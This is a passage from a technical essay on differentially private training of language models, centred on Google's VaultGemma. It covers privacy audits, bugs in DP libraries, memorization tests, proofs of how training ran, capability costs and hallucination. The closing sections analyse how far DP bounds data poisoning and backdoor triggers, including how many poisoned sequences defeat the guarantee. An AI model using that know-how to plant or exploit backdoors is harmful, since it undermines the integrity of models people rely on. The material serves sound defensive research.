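Rates of 10% and 1% give μ ≥ −1.28 + 2.33, or about 1.04. At δ = 10⁻⁵, this μ corresponds to an ε of about 4.6, twice the lower bound that the first formula gives for the same guesses. The larger figure holds only if the training procedure's privacy curve has the Gaussian shape, and the curve does not have that shape for a run with as little noise per step as VaultGemma's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 45 papers and found that several audits reported an ε without making clear that they had tested the Gaussian version.

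The choice of canaries largely determines how much an audit can detect. A canary that resembles ordinary data barely changes the model, while random gibberish may be too hard for the model to learn. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues at Google had a language model write fake emails at a raised sampling temperature, so it would choose unlikely words more often. They added 3,000 of these to a collection of real emails, fine-tuned a model on the mixture, and kept another 3,000 as a control group. They scored each canary by how much its log-probability increased during fine-tuning. The fake emails contain nobody's secrets, so the auditor can read them freely and insert each one several times to test how well the model protects a secret that a few people share. Repeating real emails would expose their authors.

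### Many runs, one run or none

Annamalai and colleagues judge an audit by whether it needs only one or two training runs, works from the program's inputs and final output without modifying the program, and gives a lower bound close to the true ε. They found audits that meet all three criteria only for simple procedures, such as a single addition of Gaussian noise, and none for DP-SGD.

The oldest audits retrain the model for every guess, which makes the guesses independent and the statistics simple. This takes hundreds or thousands of runs, too many for a large language model. Even then, an auditor who sees only the final model usually gets a loose bound, though the survey reports one exception, for logistic regression. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) reduced the number of runs to two by treating each training step as a separate trial. This gives tight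 bounds, but the auditor must insert gradients and read the noisy results inside the training program. According to the paper, such an audit would also probably miss a bug in how the program draws its batches, because it examines steps one at a time.

In a one-run audit, the auditor independently includes or excludes each of many canaries in a single training run, so the audit needs no extra runs. The auditor then guesses only about the canaries whose scores most strongly indicate whether they were included. Liu and Xiong explain the theorem behind this method, which accounts for the effect of canaries on each other within one model. If training is ε-DP, the chance of making at least a given number of correct guesses is no higher than the chance of getting at least that many heads from the same number of flips of a coin that lands heads with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 2 that probability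 is 88%. An auditor who makes 100 guesses would get 94 or more right less than 4% of the time, so 94 correct guesses refute ε = 2 at 95% confidence. If δ is positive, the bound needs a small correction.

In practice, one-run bounds for DP-SGD are far below the theoretical ε. The highest bound Annamalai and colleagues found was about 4.5 for a theoretical ε of 8, with an auditor who could insert gradients and watch every training step. Bounds are even lower when the auditor has access only to the final model. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) audited image classifiers this way. For a classifier trained at ε = 10, two versions of its specially optimized canaries gave average lower bounds of 0.72 and 0.98. At ε = 1, every type of canary gave a bound close to zero, and results varied widely between runs.

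Part of this looseness comes from the statistics and part from the training. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, removed the statistical part for the Gaussian mechanism, with and without random sampling, by modeling the selection of the most confident guesses, which earlier analyses had ignored. A full training run is harder to audit tightly because canaries interfere with each other and with the real data. Liu and Xiong avoid this interference by training on a separate task made up of unrelated synthetic examples. With one run and access only to outputs, they matched audits that used thousands of runs. However, their basic method tests whether the developer's code works, not how much the released model leaks about its own training data.

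Outsiders usually cannot add anything to the training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Even and colleagues, 2026) instead uses examples known to be in the data, such as old Wikipedia pages, and others known to be absent, such as text written after training ended. The two groups differ in more than membership. If the members are books published before 2020 and the non-members are books published after 2023, anyone could sort them by vocabulary and topic without consulting the model. A naive audit would attribute that success to leakage from the model, and could wrongly reject ε = 0 even for a program that ignores its data.

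The correction borrows from observational medical studies, where nobody assigned the treatment at random. It estimates from content alone how likely each example is to be a training member, then counts only the success beyond what this estimate predicts. On images and on a small language model, the corrected audits still gave bounds above zero. If members and non-members barely overlap, little evidence remains after the correction.

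| Audit | What the auditor needs | Main assumption | Tightness for DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many runs | Hundreds or thousands of trainings | Runs are independent | Tight with access to every step, usually loose with the final model only |
| One run | Control over which canaries enter one training | Inclusion is random for each canary | Loose |
| No run | Known members and non-members | The auditor has correctly estimated how the two groups differ | Loose, and weaker the more the groups differ |

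### Why a failed attack proves little

Annamalai and colleagues claim too much for any audit that isn't tight when they write that finding no violation assures developers and clients, at some level of confidence, that the program satisfies its guarantee. The confidence level limits how often an audit wrongly reports a violation in a correct program, but not how often it misses a violation in a faulty one. For example, if the true ε is 8 but the audit can prove only that ε is at least 4.5, a developer who claimed 5 would pass.

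A better attack may also succeed where the first one failed. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned models by training a small set of added parameters. They found that the best degree of randomness for a canary depended on how many parameters they added and on whether the attacker wanted to detect a text or reconstruct it. An auditor who chose canaries suited to one case could miss leakage in another.

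Testing a training service from outside can refute its privacy guarantee but cannot verify it, because a dishonest developer can hide violations from the tests. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, describe a service that trains privately unless part of the submitted dataset contains a valid digital signature, in which case it trains without any privacy or hands over the data. Only someone with the secret signing key can trigger this, so an auditor who submits datasets and examines the resulting models sees nothing wrong. Assuming that digital signatures cannot be forged, they prove that no efficient test of this kind can distinguish the service from one that is always private.

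### Errors in real programs

The most common known error is reporting the ε for independent random sampling when the data was shuffled instead, as many developers do. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) measured the difference with many-run audits of real training. For a small image classifier with a reported ε of 1.0, the audit proved an ε of at least 3.46 when batches held 100 examples, so the true guarantee was at least three times weaker than the reported one.

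With batches of 1,000, the same audit gave 0.96, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it. The gaps often appeared only with small batches and attackers who could insert gradients. They still disprove the reported ε, because the definition covers every attacker. The gaps were larger in programs that shuffle only part of the data at a time, or that form the batches first and then shuffle their order. For a reported ε of 0.1, audits showed that the true ε was at least 0.29 with the first shortcut and at least 1.00 with the second. Annamalai and colleagues found one or the other in 2.6% of the public repositories they examined. Those repositories hold code for non-private training, which developers often adapt when they add privacy.

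Auditors with access to the source code can find errors much more cheaply. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, run a program on two datasets that differ in one record. On the second run, they force every noise-adding step to return the same output as on the first. Anything that still differs outside those steps has leaked from the data. They also check whether the inputs to each noise-adding step differ by more than the program assumes. They audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations:

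- SmartNoise limited extreme values in the data, then computed its statistics from the original, unlimited values.
- In one part of Synthcity, certain settings reduced the noise to zero.
- MOSTLY AI's engine could apply two private computations to the same column and count the privacy cost of only one.
- Opacus, a library for DP-SGD, set its expected batch size from the exact number of training examples, which is itself private if neighboring datasets can differ in size.

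The Opacus error matters mainly for small datasets. A user had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier. The audit found no violation in the DP-SGD code of JAX-Privacy, the library used to train VaultGemma, but it does not cover the rest of Google's training program. VaultGemma also avoids the shuffling error because its developers drew batches by random sampling.

Sometimes a program correctly implements a faulty formula. In *SnapAudit*, Xia, Liu and Xiong (2026) tested systems that add noise to a language model's answers to protect private examples in the prompt. They found that the classical rule for choosing the amount of Gaussian noise gives too little when ε is large, so actual leakage exceeded the claimed limit.

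### Two tests of VaultGemma

Two research teams have tested how much VaultGemma memorized, with results that seem to conflict. Google's team took about one million samples of training text, spread uniformly across the source collections, and ran the usual extraction test on each with a 50-token prompt. *VaultGemma* reports that no continuation matched the training text, even approximately. The same test did detect memorization in every Gemma model trained without DP.

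Diwan and colleagues chose their texts to be as easy to memorize as possible. They began with 15,000 sequences of 100 tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. Each sequence occurs at least five times in the Pile, its first half has only one continuation there, and its second half is not merely repetitive. Converting the text to VaultGemma's tokens left 14,460 sequences.

| Model | Exact match, one attempt | Within 10% edit distance, one attempt | Exact match, best of five attempts |
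|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 10.7% | 18.2% | not reported |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma (7 billion) | 13.6% | 21.2% | not reported |

Both results can be true, because VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence at a time. A uniform sample consists mostly of text that occurs once. The guarantee protects such text at ε = 2, and even ordinary models rarely memorize it. For a passage that occurs in five training sequences, the guarantee weakens to ε = 10, which rules out very little. So neither result conflicts with the published ε. Neither test could have measured ε, because nobody randomly chose which texts to include in training.

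At 95% confidence, zero matches in a million also does not rule out a true rate of three in a million. If that rate applied to all of the roughly 12.7 billion training sequences, the model could complete about 38,000 of them.

The second test has two larger gaps. Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not confirm whether or how often the model had trained on a given sequence. They also had no control set of comparable text that the model had never seen. Some of the 7.6% may be text that a good model can complete anyway, like the sequences that models retrained by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues completed after every exact copy was removed. Mitchell and colleagues correct for this in their reconstruction tests by subtracting the number of unseen canaries that the model completes. Without that correction, 7.6% is a completion rate, and the extraction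 rate could be lower.

Some of the completions are nevertheless hard to explain without memorization. In one, the model received the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of 40 characters that looks random, and produced the second half correctly. The chance of guessing the remaining 20 characters is about one in 10²⁴, so the hash must have been in the training data.

The comparison with Gemma 2 suggests DP reduced memorization by about 30%, but it doesn't isolate the effect. Gemma 2 has twice as many parameters as VaultGemma, and larger models memorize more. Llama 3.2 is the same size but was trained on different data. A better comparison would be a model with VaultGemma's size, data and training schedule but without clipping and noise, tested on the same sequences and on a control set.

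### Proving how the training was run

Outside tests cannot verify a privacy guarantee, so an auditor needs evidence from the training run itself. The developer has a motive to add less noise than claimed, because every reduction in noise improves the model. One option is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a computation on secret data was correct without revealing the data. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the dataset without disclosing it. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies the method to a simpler type of model, describes the two essential properties of such a proof. A developer can produce a valid proof only by knowing a dataset from which the stated procedure yields the model, and the proof reveals nothing about the dataset or the model beyond the commitments. *PAC to the Future* (2026) describes a system called Confidential-DPproof that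 produces such proofs for DP-SGD.

The difficulty is the amount of computation, since the proof has to cover nearly every gradient and every random number in the run. Bell and colleagues report that the earlier method needed about 100 hours for logistic regression on a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their method took three hours on a laptop, because checking that a solution is close to optimal takes less work than finding it. The verifier needs only one gradient per training example, however long the training took. But their privacy proof requires a convex problem, one whose error function has no separate valleys where training could get stuck, and neural networks do not meet this condition.

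*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) puts the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for neural networks at more than 1,000 times the computation used in training, even for a model with ten million parameters. VaultGemma is a hundred times larger than that. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) limits the overhead by covering only fine-tuning that changes a small set of parameters. A valid proof under its scheme rules out swapped examples, skipped updates and altered settings.

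Secure hardware requires much less computation. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor that can certify to outsiders which program it is running. Most of these environments are in ordinary processors, which are too slow for training. Training small language models took eight to nine times as long when Ge and colleagues ran the whole process inside a trusted execution environment. Graphics chips do most AI training, but only the newest ones fully support trusted execution environments of their own.

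Ge and colleagues therefore divide the work between an untrusted graphics chip and a trusted processor. The graphics chip computes and clips the gradients, and must submit their average before it receives the noise for that step. The trusted processor generates the noise, updates the model and recomputes a random 10% of the steps, without revealing in advance which ones. If the developer fakes 50 steps, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. On versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two older language models, the method increased training time by 4.4% to 14.9%.

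Because the checks are random, a developer who fakes ten steps escapes detection about 35% of the time. Ge and colleagues found that faking fewer than 50 steps brought little or no benefit in the attacks they tried, but they do not claim this for every attack. The checker must also tolerate small rounding differences between the two kinds of chip, and a developer could hide small changes within that tolerance. Ge and colleagues prove a limit on the total size of such changes, but not on how much those changes could improve the model. Their experiments used a single graphics chip, whereas VaultGemma was trained on 2,048 specialized chips. Google's technical report describes no comparable check.

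Cebere, Erb and colleagues point out that zero-knowledge proofs establish that a program matches its description, but the program described may not satisfy the claimed ε. For example, a developer who shuffled the data but calculated ε as if it had been randomly sampled could prove every step of the run and still publish the wrong value.

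## What differential privacy costs in capability

Differentially private training makes models less capable. Part of that loss follows from the privacy guarantee, so no private algorithm could avoid it. The rest comes from DP-SGD, and a better algorithm might recover it.

### Why accurate models memorize

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why limiting the influence of single examples can reduce the accuracy of classifiers, which are models that assign labels to examples. Feldman measures memorization by an example's influence, meaning how much training on the example raises the chance that the model labels it correctly.

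Feldman treats the data as a mixture of many small groups. For example, pictures labeled "bird" show different species, angles and surroundings. A few groups are common and many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. The argument assumes that the learner has no advance information about how common each group is, and often cannot infer a group's label without an example from it. It also assumes that learning the label of one example improves predictions for the rest of its group.

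Suppose one picture in a dataset of 50,000 resembles nothing else there. If pictures of its kind make up one in 50,000 of all pictures, more will turn up later and the label is worth remembering, but if they make up one in 50 million, the label is practically useless. It is impossible to tell which is true from a single picture. Remembering a useless label does no harm if it is correct, so the most accurate strategy is to memorize the labels of all such pictures.

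Feldman calculates how much extra error results from not learning the labels of examples that are the only ones from their group. The calculation uses 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 groups, where the second most common group is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group, and each such group makes up, on average, about 0.47/50,000 of future data. A model that learns none of these labels therefore has to guess on about 8% of future predictions. With ten equally likely labels, a tenth of those guesses are right, which leaves about 7 percentage points of extra error. Even the best possible learner has an error of about 15% in this setting, because some groups never appear in the training data.

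Differential privacy restricts this kind of memorization. Feldman proves that for an example that is the only one from its group,

probability of the correct label ≤ e^ε · probability of the best guess without the example + δ.

The inequality that protects secrets also applies to useful information. The algorithm can't distinguish a patient's diagnosis from a rare fact that users would like the model to know, so it limits how much the model can learn of either.

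The unavoidable loss depends on how hard the answer is to guess. With ten equally likely labels and ε = 2, a private classifier can be right up to 74% of the time on examples seen once, and the unavoidable loss in Feldman's example shrinks to about 2 points. But suppose a language model has to name an inventor's birthplace, and 10,000 towns are equally likely. If the fact occurs in one privacy unit, ε = 2 limits the chance of a correct answer to 0.07%. By group privacy, the limit rises to about 0.5% for two units, 4% for three and 30% for four, and with five units there is no limit. So at ε = 2, the guarantee rules out reliable knowledge only of facts that are hard to guess and occur in very few units.

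Differential privacy also reduces accuracy more for some populations than for others. Feldman compares a population with 50,000 examples and one with 10,000, each divided into 5,000 groups. At an ε of about 1.8, the privacy guarantee forces a loss of about 1.5 points for the larger population and 3.5 points for the smaller. A developer could even out the accuracy by giving the smaller population a weaker guarantee, but its members would then have less privacy protection.

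Experiments on images support the theory. Feldman cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing that the images an ordinary model gets right but a private model gets wrong are mostly outliers or unusual examples of their class. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) found that removing memorized examples from the training data significantly reduced accuracy. It also found many pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where the model needed to train on the first to recognize the second.

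It is less certain how much of this carries over to other data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites a confirmation for language tasks but considers it unclear whether the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets. More data can also reduce the need to memorize. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) prove that, for several simple classification problems, an accurate learner must retain less information about its training data as the number of examples grows. But *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that models can combine memorized rare examples to handle new cases, which would make forgetting them more harmful than Feldman's calculation suggests.

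Theory also gives some reason to expect that language generation under privacy needs more data but remains possible. In *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*, Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026) study an idealized task in which an algorithm sees valid strings from an unknown language, one at a time, and must eventually produce only new valid strings. They prove that a private algorithm can do this for any countable list of candidate languages. But for some lists of k languages, a private algorithm needs a number of strings proportional to k/ε, while an ordinary one needs only one. Identifying the language exactly can become impossible under DP if an adversary chooses the order of the strings.

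### Why batches are large and models small

These results apply to every private algorithm. To measure how much DP-SGD in particular reduces capability, McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models, an older type of language model that fills in words removed from a text. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels, each half the next higher one, and also without noise.

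To save computation, the researchers used real batches of 1,024 sequences in every run and set the noise-batch ratio directly. They then calculated which combinations of ε, dataset size and batch size would give each ratio. They used these measurements to predict the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for training runs they had not done. They expect the method to somewhat underestimate the benefit of large batches.

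"Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models" reports that the best model for a given amount of computation is typically at least ten times smaller with DP than without. With 10²² arithmetic operations, for example, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, while the usual rule for ordinary training recommends about 10 billion. That rule also recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas a good ratio under DP is usually between 1,000 and 100,000 for ε between 1 and 10.

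Noise harms a large model more because DP-SGD adds it to every parameter. Quadrupling the number of parameters doubles the length of the noise vector, but clipping still limits each example's gradient to the same length. Larger batches are therefore often a better use of computation than a larger model, because they reduce the noise in the average gradient.

Enlarging the batch helps only up to a point. Doubling it also doubles the chance that a given step uses a given example, so keeping the same ε requires a higher noise multiplier. The increase is slight for small batches, but for very large ones the multiplier has to grow almost as fast as the batch, so enlarging the batch further adds little benefit. With VaultGemma's settings, using the entire dataset at every step would have taken about 24,500 times as much computation per step, but would have lowered the noise-batch ratio only about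 16-fold at the same ε and δ.

Under differential privacy, extra computation can stop improving a model. With 100 million training sequences, each from a different person, and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues found that performance levels off at around 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. To benefit from more computation, a developer would need more data or a larger ε. Increasing only the data or only ε also brings diminishing returns, so developers have to increase computation, data and ε together.

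Developers who use the settings of ordinary training for differentially private training lose much more capability than they need to. McKenna and colleagues compared several ways of using 10¹⁹ operations to train on a dataset of 10 million sequences. A model with 335 million parameters and batches of 1,295 sequences, close to what the rule for ordinary training recommends, performed very poorly at most values of ε. Across their comparisons, well-chosen settings gave similar results with 5 to 100 times less computation.

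Weakening the guarantee recovers little of the lost capability. At ε = 1,000, which offers no meaningful protection against membership tests, the best number of tokens per parameter still follows a pattern closer to the one at ε = 1 than to the one in ordinary training. A developer can therefore accept much of DP-SGD's capability loss and get almost no formal privacy in return.

McKenna and colleagues estimate that optimally training a model with a billion parameters would take data from about a billion people, 10²³ operations and an ε of around 10. VaultGemma reached ε = 2 at that size partly because its privacy unit is a sequence rather than a person, and its dataset contains about 12.7 billion sequences, which is more than the number of people alive.

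### What VaultGemma's training bought

VaultGemma processed roughly 53 trillion tokens in training (steps times batch size times sequence length), or about 53,000 per parameter. The run took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, by the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token. The same computation would train a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

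According to *VaultGemma*, the developers also shortened the training sequences to 1,024 tokens to free up computation for the large batches they needed. The model therefore never trained on connections between passages more than 1,024 tokens apart.

The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of about the same size that Google trained without DP, and with the largest version of GPT-2 (2019, 1.5 billion parameters). The table shows scores in percent on four of the tests. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, HellaSwag tests the ability to pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, SIQA tests reasoning about social situations, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge without offering a choice of answers.

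| Test | Score from guessing | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | about 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA | about 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA | near 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma keeps about 80% of Gemma 3's above-chance performance on SIQA, 58% on ARC-Easy, 39% on HellaSwag and 28% on TriviaQA. The large loss on TriviaQA is expected from Feldman's argument, since many of its answers are rare facts. HellaSwag mostly tests common language patterns and everyday events, so the loss there suggests that the noise also interferes with learning things that occur often.

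The developers describe VaultGemma as comparable to models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier. That is fair on average, but the comparison varies by task. VaultGemma correctly answers nearly twice as many trivia questions as the older GPT-2 but does clearly worse on HellaSwag.

DP accounts for only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3. Gemma 3 also had different data and a newer training recipe than VaultGemma, which used those of Gemma 2. But comparing VaultGemma with a non-private copy of itself would understate how much DP reduces capability, because a developer who did not need privacy could use the same computation to train a much larger model.

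### Rare facts and false statements

A model that has not learned a fact may leave it out or invent something in its place. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested whether DP makes models hallucinate more, meaning state more falsehoods. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model whose training data ends in 2020, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI and 231 on science that did not exist when GPT-J was trained. The privacy unit was a sequence of 512 tokens.

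The researchers then gave each model an article's title and had it write the text. They scored the results with FactScore, which uses a language model to split a text into separate claims and check each against a reference, here the original article. The score is the percentage of claims the reference supports.

| Version of GPT-J | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
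| Fine-tuned without DP on older Wikipedia articles only | 30.3 | 52.6 |
| Fine-tuned without DP on the new articles | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned on the new articles at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the new articles at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Both private models scored below the model fine-tuned on the same articles without DP, although the difference at ε = 16 on the AI articles is not statistically significant. In the table, the private models are about as accurate as models that never saw the new articles, so DP mainly kept them from learning new facts. This is a more limited conclusion than that of Ramesh and colleagues, who conclude that private training increases hallucination. On subjects from GPT-J's original training data, they found no significant difference between private and ordinary fine-tuning, so the noise did not noticeably damage what the model already knew.

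Either way, the practical danger is that the model writes a confident article about a subject it has failed to learn. Five graduate students who checked claims from 30 AI topics also found the private model less accurate. On half of those topics, both the ordinary model and the private model at ε = 16 had automatic scores of at least 50%. For that half, the students judged that the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's. The two models' automatic scores there were comparable, so FactScore may understate the effect of DP. However, the students and the automatic checker often disagreed about whether the source supported a claim, so neither set of figures is precise.

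The private models often predicted the text of the articles better on average than the ordinary model, even though they wrote less accurate articles, so the usual measure of training success would not have revealed the problem. This is also a reason for caution about the scaling laws, since McKenna and colleagues chose the best settings by how well the models predicted text.

Ramesh and colleagues also compared VaultGemma with other pretrained models, including a Gemma 2 model with the same data mixture but twice as many parameters. The last column of the table covers 250 random older Wikipedia articles.

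| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion) | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| VaultGemma (1 billion) | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma scores 6 to 11 points below the Gemma 2 model, and the difference in size probably explains part of that. More strikingly, it scores about the same as GPT-2 on the science articles, even though its training data probably included these articles and GPT-2 predates all of them. GPT-2's training data may have covered some of the subjects in other texts, since many of the scientific concepts are older than their Wikipedia articles.

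One likely cause of the errors is that DP spreads a model's probability over more possible next words. The researchers found that it took more of GPT-J's most probable tokens to reach 90% of the total probability after private fine-tuning, and more still at smaller ε. Raising a model's sampling temperature also spreads probability over more tokens, but it doesn't change their ranking. On the new articles, private training changed the ranking too, so a wrong name could become more probable than the right one.

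### How often a fact must recur

Ramesh and colleagues tested how much repetition it takes to overcome the noise by training GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass through the data, over 15 passes. Without DP, a pretrained GPT-2 learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 and below, it learned none, even those that appeared 900 times in total. A GPT-2 trained from random parameters needed 30 repetitions per pass at ε = 1,311 and learned nothing at any smaller ε.

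The guarantee does not require this failure. For a fact that appears in 60 training examples, group privacy at ε = 13 permits any outcome. The noise in DP-SGD erased facts that a private algorithm could in principle have learned, so a better algorithm might retain them under the same guarantee.

The repetition counts do not apply directly to large models. The experiment used five facts at each of six frequencies, which makes only 580 sentences per pass. If the training data contained nothing else, even a batch of all 580 sentences at ε = 13 would have had a noise-batch ratio about 1,000 times VaultGemma's. VaultGemma answers some trivia questions correctly at ε = 2 because its very large batches reduce the noise. The experiment is a better guide for organizations that want to fine-tune a model privately on a few hundred documents, and its result is discouraging for them.

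### Private fine-tuning of an ordinary model

Most developers cannot afford to pretrain a model with DP, but they can take a model that someone else pretrained without it and use DP only when fine-tuning on sensitive data. Pretraining already covers grammar, general facts and common tasks, so the model has much less to learn under DP. McKenna and colleagues cite several studies in which this approach performed well. However, the experiments with GPT-J suggest that the model keeps its old knowledge but learns few new facts from the private data. A hospital might use this approach to teach a model the format of its discharge summaries, but should not rely on it to teach the details of a rare treatment from a handful of records.

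The main objection to private fine-tuning is that it leaves the pretraining data unprotected. *VaultGemma* cites Tramèr and colleagues (2024) for the argument that calling a privately fine-tuned model private can create a false sense of security, because the label applies only to the fine-tuning data. The model may have memorized personal information during pretraining, and private fine-tuning does not remove it. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone can search them for that information. McKenna and colleagues add that developers often train on web text without its authors' explicit consent, so the fact that the text is public does not settle whether using it is acceptable.

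Supporters of private fine-tuning can reply that the guarantee is sound if the developer states what it covers. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a June 2026 talk, Sinha of Google, one of VaultGemma's developers, defined the goal as protecting a specific fine-tuning dataset from extraction. A company that adapts a model to its customers' messages itself creates the risk that those messages will be extracted. Refusing to use an ordinary pretrained model would not remove anything that model had already memorized, and would leave the company with a much weaker model.

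Fine-tuning with differential privacy does not protect information that also appears in the pretraining data. If a patient's story is in a hospital's records and also on a web page used in pretraining, the model may reveal it even if the hospital fine-tunes privately. Ramesh and colleagues used articles written after 2020 partly because any overlap with GPT-J's pretraining data would have invalidated the privacy guarantee. Developers who use a model with undisclosed pretraining data cannot check for such overlap.

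The objection also affects how to interpret reports of good performance. If a privately fine-tuned model does well on a test, much of its ability may come from data that DP did not protect. The result then shows that DP does little harm when a model has little left to learn, but it is weak evidence of how much capability a model would lose by learning everything privately. VaultGemma's scores are better evidence of that.

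### Attempts to reduce the cost

Google announced *VaultGemma* in September 2025 as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. As of December 2026, no developer appears to have released a larger one. A larger model would need more computation and, according to McKenna and colleagues' results, more data or a larger ε to be worth training.

Some recent work reduces the compute needed to find good training settings. The learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter update, is especially important, and choosing it usually takes many trial runs. In ordinary training, a method called Maximal Update Parametrization lets developers find the best learning rate on a small model and use it on a larger one. It works by keeping the size of the updates consistent as the network's layers get wider.

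Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, show that reusing a small model's learning rate on a larger model fails under DP when noise makes up most of each update. The noise grows with the width of the layers, while the useful part of the gradient does not. If the total size of the update stays the same, the useful part shrinks by the square root of the width, so a layer four times as wide learns half as much per step. They adjust the noise and clipping in the small model until each layer has the same ratio of noise to useful gradient as in the large one. On image classifiers and GPT-2, learning rates chosen this way performed at least as well as rates tuned separately for each model.

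This saves computation on trial runs but does not reduce the noise in the final run. Ramesh and colleagues tested a method that changes how training distributes noise, and found that it did not reduce hallucination.

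## How far a privacy guarantee protects against poisoned data

Differential privacy limits how much one privacy unit can change a model, whatever the unit contains and whoever wrote it. It therefore also limits data poisoning, in which an attacker plants or alters training examples to change how a model behaves. Poisoning often aims to create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Differential privacy doesn't have to recognize the poisoned text or the trigger, as many defenses try to do, because its inequality holds for every possible unit and every behavior, including responses to prompts that contain the trigger. But the guarantee weakens as the number of poisoned units grows, and an attacker can usually plant more than one.

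### The bound for several poisoned units

Let p₀ be the probability that a model trained on clean data gives a certain harmful response to a certain prompt. Suppose the attacker's units enter the dataset one at a time, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities after each addition. Each dataset differs from the one before it by a single unit, so the DP inequality applies at every step:

p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₀ + δ

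p₂ ≤ e^ε · p₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε) · p₀ + δ(1 + e^ε)

Each further unit multiplies everything so far by e^ε and adds another δ. After k units, the δ terms form a geometric series, and the result is

p_k ≤ e^(kε) · p₀ + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2023) uses this form of group privacy to study poisoning when many devices or organizations train one shared model. The next table applies the same form of group privacy to VaultGemma, with ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one sequence.

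| Poisoned sequences | Highest probability if the clean probability is 0.001 | Highest probability if the clean probability is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | about 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 0.055 | about 10⁻⁹ |
| 3 | 0.40 | about 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 4 | no limit | about 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 12 | no limit | 0.46 |
| 13 | no limit | no limit |

The bound stops limiting the probability of a behavior once its right side reaches 1. For a behavior that a clean model shows with probability 0.001, that happens at four poisoned sequences. Applying the same inequality to the absence of the behavior still keeps the behavior's probability below about 0.9997, but this is no practical help. If a clean model would never show the behavior, the bound holds for longer because only the δ term can grow, but it still provides no limit from 13 sequences onward.

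These figures are for insertions, where a poisoned sequence fills a place that would otherwise be blank. Rewriting an existing sequence counts as two changes, so the bound in the middle column is already too loose to guarantee anything after two rewritten sequences. The figures also assume that the poisoned text affects only the sequences that contain it. If adding a document shifts where the packing program cuts the text after it, many more sequences change.

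### How many documents an attack needs

Whether protection against three or four sequences is useful depends on how many an attacker needs. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured this for training without DP in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, giving each about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that linked a trigger phrase to meaningless text, and tested whether the trigger made the model produce gibberish. They trained 72 models in all, with three runs of each configuration.

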